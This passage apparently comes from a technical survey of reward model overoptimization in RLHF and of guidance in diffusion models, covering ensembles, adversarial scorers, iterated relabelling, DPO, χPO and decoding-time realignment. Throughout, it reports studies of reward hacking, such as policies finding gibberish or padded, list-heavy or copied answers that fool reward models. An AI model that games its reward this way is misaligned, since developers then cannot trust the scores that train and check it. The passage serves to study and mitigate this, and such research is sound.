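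Small changes to text seem to be weak attacks. When Bukharin and colleagues swapped words for synonyms, the proxy and the gold model ranked two answers differently for 19% of test prompts. But the swaps never produced an answer that the proxy scored above average and the gold model scored near the bottom of its range, whereas Adv-RM produced one for every test prompt. The synonym method dates from an earlier generation of text classifiers, so a modern version might do better.

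PPO has no access to the scorer's gradient, which could also help because the language model has to sample an exploit before training can reinforce it. A fluent reference model will rarely sample gibberish.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*) come closest to testing these explanations. They trained a language model with reinforcement learning, using only the reward model's scores and no KL penalty. They placed a fixed token substitution between the two models, so fluent writing reached the reward model as gibberish. At first, about 1% of these texts outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. After training, all 800 did, with an average score of 43.8 against 17.5 for GPT-5. The reward model had ranked first on a public benchmark. It gave random token strings an average score of −3.4, so it did not rate all nonsense highly.

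Scores alone were enough to find the exploits, so the missing gradient is not much protection by itself. The result also suggests that a fluent reference model provides much of the protection in ordinary training. Suppose a reference model gave each token of a 2,048-token gibberish answer one chance in 100,000. The answer's prior probability would be about e^(−23,600). Under the exponential formula, a lead of 26 points multiplies an answer's odds by e^(26/β), which makes up for such a low prior only if β is below about 0.001. The real gibberish was repetitive, and repetition makes later tokens easier to predict, so the true threshold would be higher.

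This explanation is unconfirmed because Zhang and colleagues report no matching run without the substitution. Bukharin's ordinary runs stayed mostly readable, but they used different reward models and settings. A fluent starting model makes gibberish harder to reach but doesn't rule it out, since Adv-RM also started from one and still found nonsense once the search rewarded disagreement between scorers.

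## Ensembles, robust scorers and fresh labels

If overoptimization exploits the quirks of one network, a developer should be able to reduce it by consulting several networks, training one that is harder to fool, or retraining it as the outputs change. How well this works depends on where the errors come from. Suppose scorer *i* gives an output the score

*s*ᵢ = *q* + *c* + *e*ᵢ

where *q* is the true quality, *c* is an error common to all the scorers and *e*ᵢ is an error private to scorer *i*. Averaging five scorers with independent private errors shrinks the typical private error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but leaves *c* exactly as it was. Disagreement between the scorers doesn't reveal *c* either, because subtracting one score from another cancels it.

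### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning the scores of several reward models into one:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Variance-penalized:** the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the price of disagreement.

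The table applies these rules to four answers with invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.8, 1, 1, 1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad, fools one scorer | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Bad, fools all five | 0 | 1.8, 2, 2, 2, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Excellent, one scorer underrates it | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

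The mean ranks the answer that one scorer overrates above the good answer, because a single extreme score outweighs four accurate ones. The other two rules reject that answer, but no rule rejects the answer that all five scorers overrate. The worst-case rule is also so conservative that it ranks the excellent answer below the merely good one.

The worst-case rule also needs scores on a common scale, which ordinary training does not provide. Comparisons between two answers to the same prompt determine only the difference between their scores. A reward model can therefore add 5 to every score for that prompt without changing its predictions, and the worst-case rule would then almost never use that model's scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

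### Ensembles tested with a gold model

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao's experiment to openly available models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and labelled the comparisons, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble usually contained five proxies that started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

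They ran best-of-*n* with up to 12,500 draws, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single proxy by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Gold reward never started to fall under the worst-case or variance-penalized rule, but it did under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

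Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 and ended with a much lower gold reward.

Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, but only about 20% when the rule penalized variance. So PPO drifts towards answers that the proxies score differently, as expected if it is exploiting errors specific to individual proxies.

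The conditions of this experiment favoured ensembles, though. All five proxies saw the same reversed labels, but the reversals were random, so each network probably fitted them differently. Human raters also have systematic weaknesses, such as a preference for length, which neither this experiment nor Gao's could expose.

Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, so later researchers looked for versions that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared network and reports that this also reduced overoptimization under PPO. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other approaches, including averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. However, ensemble members that share more are likely to have more errors in common.

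### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the reward models in an ensemble share a pretrained model. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the seed that set their initial parameters and the sample of text they learned from. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news without factual errors. People provided the labels for the first two.

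The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. The answers each model picked also scored lower under the other models, so part of the gain in score did not carry over to other scorers. The drop was larger when the other models had different pretraining, and larger models did not close this gap.

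Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds recovered more of the loss than ensembles whose members had different fine-tuning seeds. The table gives results for best-of-*n* on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models. The win rate is how often an even larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the reference model.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
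| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean score | 90.0% |

The best ensemble therefore removed about a third of the single model's losses, though not every loss came from exploiting the scorer. Under reinforcement learning, the judge's scores sometimes fell while the training objective improved. This happened most often with single reward models and often with fine-tuning ensembles. When the ensemble members differed in pretraining, it happened only with the smallest reward models.

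That judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to pick the better answer. Its choices confirmed that ensembles helped but revealed more overoptimization, evidently because the first judge shared some of the reward models' errors.

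The researchers identified five patterns that ensembles failed to prevent. In the assistant task, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the training data to about 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the post. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Ensembles helped little in the news task because every reward model gave high scores to very short summaries, which leave less room for mistakes.

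The raters probably did not cause the growth in lists. Roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, although raters might still have favoured them between otherwise equal answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the networks extrapolate in similar ways. An ensemble estimates uncertainty well near the cases it has difficulty separating, but underestimates it far from the training data, where all the members can be wrong in the same direction. Many networks can therefore share an error that is not in the labels. Raters did, however, slightly prefer longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference.

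### Newer repairs

Later work has tried to keep the protection of a pessimistic score without sacrificing performance. Standard robust optimization picks the policy that does best under the worst plausible version of the reward model. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, this reached a peak gold reward of only 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. Their own method, which peaked at 1.43, minimizes the worst-case *regret*, the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward any policy could have earned under the same version of the reward model. A version that lowers every answer's score equally reduces the policy's reward but not its regret, so it does not make the method more cautious.

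Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) targeted shared biases directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their reward model adds up non-negative features, and training pushes most of the features and their weights towards zero. On a test set built so that the rejected answers were longer and better formatted than the preferred ones, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for theirs. In one comparison on held-out preferences, an ensemble raised accuracy from 68.8% to 69.9%, while the new design reached 74.2%.

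Duan and colleagues also trained a language model against a larger reward model of this design and had two experts compare 50 pairs of answers. The experts preferred the trained model's answers 51% of the time and the original model's 31%. The training seems to have helped, but an ordinary reward model might also have produced an improvement, so this comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the new design.

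The simplest repair is to train a better reward model on more data. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reward model partway through training. They first trained a language model for 600 steps against a reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons, then tried three replacements. Two came from the same model family and were trained on 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and the third came from a different family and was trained on 20,000. All three narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward and raised the gold reward within 30 steps, but under all three, responses also became longer and more heavily formatted.

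The researchers had predicted this before training, using the rule

change in a feature ≈ κ · Cov(feature, new score − old score)

where the covariance is taken among answers to the same prompt and κ grows with the amount of early training. Replacing a reward model therefore reduces headings only if answers with many headings lose ground to the others. With κ fixed from earlier experiments, the rule explained 66% of the change in headings, list markers and length after 200 steps. Some of the extra formatting may have been a real improvement. The gold reward came from two other reward models, though, which may share the taste for it.

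The same study gives a reason to distrust short trials. Among a set of artificial edits to the reward model, those that narrowed the gap most after 30 steps tended to narrow it least by step 200. The three real replacements, however, ranked the same at both points.

### An adversarially trained image classifier

In images, researchers have hardened the scorer instead of adding more scorers. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, by Kawar, Ganz and Elad, describes a classifier trained on attacked pictures. For each training picture, the program:

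1. adds random noise, as for any classifier that guides a diffusion model;
2. changes the noisy picture in up to seven small steps, each following the classifier's gradient towards a wrong answer, and stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake;
3. trains the classifier to give the altered picture its correct label.

Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training constrains the classifier's gradients. The attack follows those gradients to create training examples, so changing the gradients changes the examples and therefore the loss.

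Kawar and colleagues compared this classifier with the one from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* by using each to guide the same generator, which already took the class as an input. Both classifiers had the same design and were trained on noisy pictures, so noise training can't explain a difference between them. The results are for 50,000 ImageNet pictures at 128×128, with each classifier at its best guidance weight.

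| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier, weight 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, weight 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Ordinary guidance had already improved FID by 2.94, and adversarial training improved it by a further 0.12. Precision rose and recall fell, as happens when a developer raises the guidance weight, so part of the apparent gain in quality may come from a loss of variety.

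People preferred the new pictures. The researchers generated 200 pairs, each with the same class and starting noise, and asked which picture was more realistic and better matched the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest were ties. The adversarially trained classifier won 61.5% of the pairs and the ordinary one won 31.5%, mostly because of better lighting, saturation or focus in the ordinary classifier's pictures. Because raters saw one pair at a time, the survey can't show whether variety fell across thousands of pictures.

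Based on the survey, a harder-to-fool classifier probably guides better at ordinary weights. A more relevant test would raise both weights far beyond their best values and measure how quickly human ratings fall. If exploited errors cause the decline, ratings should fall much more slowly with the adversarially trained classifier.

The sports-ball experiment by Vaeth and colleagues also suggests that better guidance may not be due to a better scorer. Without retraining the clean-trained classifier, they changed how the sampler used it and cut its FID from 126.5 to 24.3, slightly better than the noise-trained classifier's 26.6. The same changes worsened the noise-trained classifier's FID from 26.6 to 34.5.

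Bukharin and colleagues extended adversarial training to text by searching for adversarial answers and training the reward model on them. The search relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it can expose errors that only one of them makes but will miss any error they share.

### Retraining the scorer

Cannell made a more basic objection to the argument about faces. His opponents had pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. If developers freeze the discriminator and keep training the generator, the generator eventually finds a defect in it. Cannell asked why anyone would freeze it. He accepted that a stronger planner would produce plans unlike those the scorer had learned from, but thought developers could keep retraining the scorer alongside it. He answered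 the worry that a powerful system might leave no time for corrections by saying that developers could test it in a simulation first.

Another participant in the debate replied that developers avoid freezing the discriminator because they know a frozen one would fail, and that this shows the danger of connecting a strong optimizer to a scorer that is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Cannell is right that developers can choose whether to freeze the scorer, but retraining it requires correct labels for the new outputs. A discriminator gets these labels automatically, since the program always records which pictures are real. A reward model needs people to judge each new batch of answers, and it can only become as accurate as their judgements.

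Gao and colleagues estimated how much such relabelling should help. Suppose training covers a total distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If every round follows their formula for reinforcement learning, it adds (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)) to the gold reward. The total over *k* rounds is

*d*(α − β log *d*) + β*d* log *k*

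so relabelling adds β*d* log *k*. This estimate rests on two assumptions: α and β stay the same in every round, and the distances add up. The α term, which reflects noise in the reward model, doesn't change.

With the invented constants used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round reaches its peak gold reward of 1.79 at a distance of 4.48, or 20 nats. Four rounds covering the same total distance would reach a gold reward of 4.28. The formula also predicts unlimited improvement as *k* grows, because every round starts at zero distance, where the formula's slope is unrealistically infinite. Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. Even with four, each round covers only about 1.3 nats, close to the region where the formula is unreliable.

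In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 1,000 new comparisons of the latest model's answers. The researchers trained a much smaller proxy reward model on these labels, then ran PPO against it for 6,000 steps. They varied which labels the proxy used and where the language model started.

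After one round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence and became negative. By the fourth round, when the language model restarted from the reference model each time, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three, and some overoptimization remained after four.

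Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons also gave a large improvement over the first round, so the benefit did not come only from having more labels. Comparisons of the answers that training had reached were more useful than the original ones. Averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than using the latest one. With larger proxies, averaging and the worst-case rule came close to pooling the labels by the fourth round.

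These results support the direction of Gao's estimate better than its size. The slowing gains fit log *k*, which rises by 0.69 from one round to two but by only 0.29 from three to four. However, the best procedure violated both assumptions, because restarting from the reference model means that distances don't add across rounds, and pooling labels should make β smaller in later rounds.

The procedure closest to Gao's, in which each round continues from the previous model, did worst. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues let each round run far past its peak, while Gao's calculation assumes many short steps, so this isn't a fair test of the estimate. Still, the result qualifies Cannell's answer, because retraining the scorer may not rescue a language model that has already overoptimized. Developers therefore have to collect new labels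 early or be willing to start again.

### Private and shared damage

The fourth sign of the adversarial pattern is that a more robust scorer reduces the damage. The evidence is clear in language models when the reward models don't share their errors. Ensembles eliminated the fall in gold reward under best-of-*n*, at least up to 8.4 nats, while under PPO this also took a small KL penalty. With human labels, ensembles made such falls less common but did not eliminate them. The evidence from images is weaker, because the adversarially trained classifier gave only a modest improvement and nobody has measured its effect where guidance does the most harm.

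In text, most of the damage that remains after using an ensemble comes from errors its members share, and adding more networks trained on the same comparisons won't remove it. Fresh labels might correct the errors that arise because the networks extrapolate in the same way. For example, once half of a model's answers are lists, the next batch of comparisons will contain many lists, and raters can reject the pointless ones. But if the raters like the lists, each new reward model will learn that preference more accurately. The relabelling experiments can't measure this limit because they used a gold model instead of human raters.

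## Methods without a separate scorer

Ensembles, adversarial training and fresh labels are attempts to repair the scorer, but two widely used methods have no separate scorer. Classifier-free guidance steers an image generator without a classifier, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a reward model. Both still deteriorate when developers push them too far, so overoptimization can occur without a separate network to exploit.

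### Scores made from two predictions

Each method gets its score by comparing the probabilities that two generators give to the same output.

For images, Bayes' rule says that *p*(*c*|*x*), the probability that image *x* belongs to class *c*, equals *p*(*x*|*c*) · *p*(*c*)/*p*(*x*). Since *p*(*c*) is the same for every image, the ratio *p*(*x*|*c*)/*p*(*x*) works as a classifier. An image scores highly if a generator asked for a goldfish is much more likely to produce it than a generator asked for nothing in particular. Guidance needs the gradient of the score's logarithm, which is

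gradient of log *p*(*x*|*c*) − gradient of log *p*(*x*)

A diffusion model's prediction of the noise in a picture already supplies an estimate of each gradient. The program therefore runs the generator twice at every step, with and without the class, and uses

unconditional prediction + λ · (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary conditional generator. Larger values extrapolate beyond it, and λ − 1 is the guidance weight that Ho and Salimans report. One network can make both the conditional and unconditional predictions if developers hide the class in some of the training examples. Hiding it in 10% or 20% of examples worked about equally well, and 50% did worse.

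Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, derive DPO from the earlier formula for the best KL-penalized model. Solved for the reward, with π₀ as the reference model, the formula is

*r*(*y*) = β · log [π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + β · log Z

Reward models usually assume that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so log Z cancels in the subtraction. Developers can then train the language model directly by minimizing

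−log σ(β · log [π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)] − β · log [π(*b*)/π₀(*b*)])

over comparisons in which people preferred *a*. The quantity β · log(π/π₀) is the model's *implicit reward*.

Both scores are therefore logarithms of a ratio between two generators, but the methods use them differently. Classifier-free guidance extrapolates between two predictions during sampling, without changing the network's weights. DPO trains the network until its implicit reward agrees with the comparisons, then samples from it normally.

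### Guidance without a classifier gradient

Ho and Salimans argue that their method cannot be a gradient attack on a classifier, since its formula contains no classifier gradient. They add that the difference between the two noise predictions is generally not the gradient of any function, because training does not force a network's outputs to be a gradient. So the sampler is usually not following the gradient of any classifier, even an implicit one.

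FID and Inception Score still improved without a separate classifier, which addresses Ho and Salimans's worry that guidance raises such measures only by fooling classifiers. Prediction errors are still a concern. With perfect predictions, the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions would be exactly the gradient of the implicit classifier's log-probability, so any departure from a gradient is a prediction error, and a large λ multiplies it. Ho and Salimans also warn that a classifier obtained by inverting a generator is not necessarily a good one.

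High guidance weights still damage the images. Besides worsening FID, as already described, they made samples of a single class look alike, and a weight of 3 visibly saturated the colours. But people in the GLIDE experiment preferred images made with moderate weights to those made without guidance.

Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, trace the problem to the constant weight. Early in sampling, guidance pushes all pictures of a class towards the same large-scale features, which reduces variety. Late in sampling, the conditional and unconditional predictions are nearly the same, so guidance has little effect. A constant weight also pushes pictures that already match the prompt as hard as pictures that don't, and Koulischer and colleagues argue that this may cause oversaturated and stereotyped results.

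They support the argument by asking what error a constant weight would correct. It would be exactly right if the generator had learned

*p*(*x*|*c*)^(1/λ) · *p*(*x*)^(1 − 1/λ)

instead of the true *p*(*x*|*c*). Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, give about 7.5 as a typical weight for generating images from text. At that weight, the true conditional distribution would have an exponent of only about an eighth. That might describe a generator that has barely learned to follow a difficult prompt, but it seems a poor description of one drawing a common object.

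Koulischer and colleagues assume instead that the learned distribution is an ordinary average, with a share *m* of the true conditional distribution and 1 − *m* of the unconditional one. If R is the learned ratio *p*(*x*|*c*)/*p*(*x*), the right weight is then

λ = R/(R − (1 − *m*))

With *m* = 0.9, the rule sets λ to 1.01, which is almost no guidance, for a picture that fits its prompt well (R = 10). It raises λ to 2 at R = 0.2 and to 11 at R = 0.11. This rule clearly beat constant guidance on 512×512 ImageNet pictures and roughly matched a method that applies guidance only during a middle interval of the steps. On text prompts, the weights were larger for complicated prompts than for simple ones.

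Pokle and colleagues learn the guidance weight from data. They point out that the generator's ordinary training loss can't be used for this, because minimizing it would always result in no guidance. The conditional prediction already minimizes that loss, so any extrapolation makes it worse. Instead, they train a discriminator to tell noisy real pictures from guided ones, and a small network to choose weights that make the two hard to distinguish. They alternate between training the two networks, so the discriminator stays unfrozen, as Cannell had in mind. The learned schedule beat constant weights on text-to-image benchmarks. The training objective can also include a reward such as the CLIP score, so the method is not entirely free of a separate scorer.

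Both repairs are based on the idea that samples depart from the data because guidance extrapolates where no correction is needed. This explanation doesn't require the sampler to have found an adversarial example. Better weights can't fully solve the problem, because guidance distorts samples even when the predictions are exact, as the solved models described earlier show.

### Language models trained without a reward model

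In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same rise and fall in text and compared three direct preference methods. The margin *z* is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

| Method | Loss | Effect of a growing *z* |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(*z*) | The loss always falls a little further |
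| IPO (identity preference optimization) | (*z* − 1)² | The loss rises again once *z* passes 1 |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | max(0, 1 − *z*) | The loss stays at zero once *z* reaches 1 |

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They then trained each model for one epoch, a single pass through 92,000 human comparisons of summaries. They ran every combination of method and model size with seven values of β, which gave seven KL budgets. GPT-4 served as the gold judge, and they measured how often it chose the model's summary over the human-written one in the dataset for 256 held-out posts.

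For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose KL budgets, most runs did best about a quarter of the way through the epoch, then declined while the divergence kept growing. No run had yet seen the same comparison twice, so the decline was not overfitting from repeated passes over the data.

The optimized model's size mattered more than in Gao's experiment, perhaps because here that model also supplies the reward. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference, and its performance started to decline almost immediately. The largest model declined less, and under IPO it showed little or no decline. Only DPO keeps rewarding a larger margin without limit, but SLiC performed similarly, so that feature alone can't explain the decline.

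A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the judge is GPT-4 rather than a human reader, so small dips in any one curve mean little. It is much stronger evidence that the hump recurs across methods, sizes and budgets. Similar curves also appeared with Google's Gemma2-2b on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao's reinforcement-learning formula, *d*(α − β log *d*), with the win rate in place of the gold reward. Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and β is a fitted constant, not the KL coefficient. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, the form of Gao's best-of-*n* formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support the square-root scale and a single hump, but they can't show that direct preference methods follow the reinforcement-learning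 formula in particular.

### Length and other misleading signals

Answer length again accounts for part of the problem. The researchers regressed implicit reward on answer length and measured how much of the variation a linear fit explained. Length explained more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad.

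With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a length penalty changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but the win rate still peaked and then declined, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. The penalized model won more often after a correction for length, but it did worse than the unpenalized model at small divergences. These models therefore overuse other features besides length.

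The usual training statistics were of little use for detecting overoptimization. A DPO or SLiC model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred had almost no relation to its win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no better at predicting win rate.

"The proxy reward rises" is also harder to interpret here, because the implicit reward changes as the model does. Its average on preferred answers usually falls during training. Some decline is normal, because developers often fine-tune the reference model on those same answers, which makes them typical of that model, and a model that moves away from its reference will on average make such answers less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first improved as the probabilities of preferred answers fell and only later worsened.

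### What the comparisons leave open

According to Rafailov, a DPO-trained model overoptimizes because the comparisons constrain it too little. The loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. If β is 0.1, predicting a human choice with 90% probability requires the preferred answer's probability to rise by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, relative to the rejected one's. The model can do this by making the preferred answer more likely or, with the same loss, by halving that answer's probability and cutting the rejected one's by a factor of 7 billion. In the second case, the lost probability must go to other answers, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

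The researchers give an even simpler case, with three possible answers and two contradictory judgements, one for the first answer over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss is lowest when the first two answers have equal implicit rewards. If they started out equally likely, the model must then give them equal probability. It can give each of them half, or it can give nearly all the probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged, and split the rest equally between the first two.

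To see whether training drifts this way, they built a small tree of choices with three options at each point, so they could track the probability of every path. A small recurrent network first imitated three example paths and then learned from a single comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, often to just a few of them, and could make the paths in the comparison much less likely. The results varied considerably between repeated DPO runs, as expected if many solutions fit the data equally well. A single comparison is an extreme case, but real datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers.

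PPO has some protection against overoptimization that DPO lacks. It generates new answers throughout training, so the KL penalty applies to whatever the model currently produces, while DPO only evaluates answers in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's KL constraint holds at the ideal solution but not during training. They also cite a proof that offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, need data covering every policy the model might adopt, whereas online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best one.

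### A penalty on unfamiliar answers

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also treat overoptimization as a problem of poor coverage. They measure how well the reference model's answers cover those of a new model π by

C = average of π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) over answers *y* written by π

The coefficient is 1 if the models are identical and becomes very large if π often writes answers that the reference model almost never writes. In the earlier toy example with three outputs, raising the strength from 2 to 3 increases the KL divergence from 0.51 to 2.27 nats but increases C from about 8 to 478, almost entirely because of the rare bad output. The logarithm of C is the second-order Rényi divergence, discussed earlier as a remedy for heavy-tailed rewards.

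Huang and colleagues prove that a reward model's error on the new model's answers is at most roughly √C times its error on the reference model's. Penalizing C therefore discourages the new model from giving answers about which there is little information. C differs from the chi-squared divergence only by a constant and a scale factor, so they call their method chi-squared preference optimization (χPO).

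The change to DPO takes one line of code. The new method replaces DPO's log *z*, where *z* = π(*y*)/π₀(*y*), with *z* + log *z*, and it also clips extreme differences. The logarithm is needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward can't then be recovered from the model. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal model multiplies any answer's probability by at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, compared with about exp(R/β) for DPO. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these expressions equal 11 and about 22,026.

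An example adapted from theirs shows the effect. A model can give four answers and learns from 1,000 comparisons. It is given the information that one of two rare answers is excellent and the other worthless, but not which. There is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, and the model may then rate the worthless one as excellent. The last two columns give the best policies for that mistaken reward at β = 0.05.

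| Answer | Reference probability | True value | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99% |
| Rare, excellent | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | ~0% | ~0% |
| Rare, worthless | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Common, worthless | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | ~0% | ~0% |

With the same mistaken reward, DPO lowers the expected value from the reference model's 0.25 to 0.02, while χPO raises it to 0.50. DPO also makes every answer in the data less likely, including the decent one. Researchers have observed a similar effect in real training.

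The comparison depends on β. At β = 0.1, DPO would reach 0.43 in this example, and a developer might well choose that value. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β. Several other groups had proposed adding ordinary imitation training to DPO as a remedy, but this also fails in the same construction.

The main theorem guarantees that, with enough comparisons, the new method does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover adequately. The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the standard preference model with a true underlying reward, so it protects against gaps in the comparisons but not against comparisons that are consistently wrong. The required amount of data also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

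### Turning up the weight on a language model

Language models can also extrapolate while they write, exactly as classifier-free guidance does. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, combine a reference model with a version of it trained on human preferences. Before choosing each token, both models produce logits, the raw scores that determine the token probabilities. The program then uses

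reference logits + λ · (aligned logits − reference logits)

which is the image formula with the reference model in place of the unconditional prediction. The method follows from the exponential formula. If the aligned model is optimal for a penalty β, then π₀ · (π/π₀)^λ, suitably normalized, is optimal for a penalty β/λ. Developers can thus try out weaker or stronger penalties without retraining.

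Liu and colleagues applied this to Zephyr-7b, a chat model trained with DPO, and prompted it for instructions on making a fake credit card. At λ = 0 it gave them. At 1/6 its response was disapproving but included a general overview, and at 1 it refused. At 10 it still refused, but words ran together and the sentences began to break down. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions graded by GPT-4, the model was already close to its best score at λ = 1.

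A second experiment used a model that Google had trained with reinforcement learning to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. The model invented content at a λ of about 0.01, wrote faithful prose at 2, and copied the arguments word for word at 5, with stray characters between them. Copying is a plausible way to exploit the reward, because a copy can't contain invented arguments.

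A higher weight can help. On Reddit summaries, weights above 1 improved on a model trained with a policy-gradient method and β = 0.1, as judged by PaLM 2. Models retrained with a weaker KL penalty also improved, so the original penalty had been too strong. With DPO at the same nominal β, the best weight was below 1. The two training procedures differ in other ways, but the contrast fits Raheja and Pochhi's point that DPO does not enforce its KL constraint during training.

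The garbled text at high weights can be explained without a separate scorer, because a high weight can turn a small side effect of preference training into the model's main behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises one sensible token's probability from 50% to 60% and an odd token's from 0.1% to 1%. At λ = 1 the odd token is still rare. But its probability has grown tenfold and the sensible one's by only a fifth, so the odd token overtakes it at a λ of about 2.9, and at 10 it is over three million times as likely.

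Some of the damage may come from the procedure itself, which reweights one token at a time without considering how the answer will continue, whereas the exact formula reweights whole answers. Image guidance similarly reweights noisy images one step at a time and misses its target distribution. Liu and colleagues did not retrain Zephyr with a penalty weak enough to match λ = 10, so the model's broken sentences can't be attributed to the implicit reward alone.

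### Extrapolation is enough

Overoptimization does not need a separate scorer. A model trained with DPO defines an implicit reward, and errors in that reward matter even though training never generates answers or searches for ones with a high implicit reward. In Rafailov's tree, the probability reached unseen paths as a side effect of fitting the comparison.

In text, extrapolating beyond the data is therefore enough to produce the rise and fall. Images require even less, because strong guidance can reduce variety even when every prediction is exact. These findings support a looser analogy between the two fields, in which both push a learned difference further than the data justify. They also weaken the case for treating every rise and fall as adversarial, since the same curve appears without an attack.

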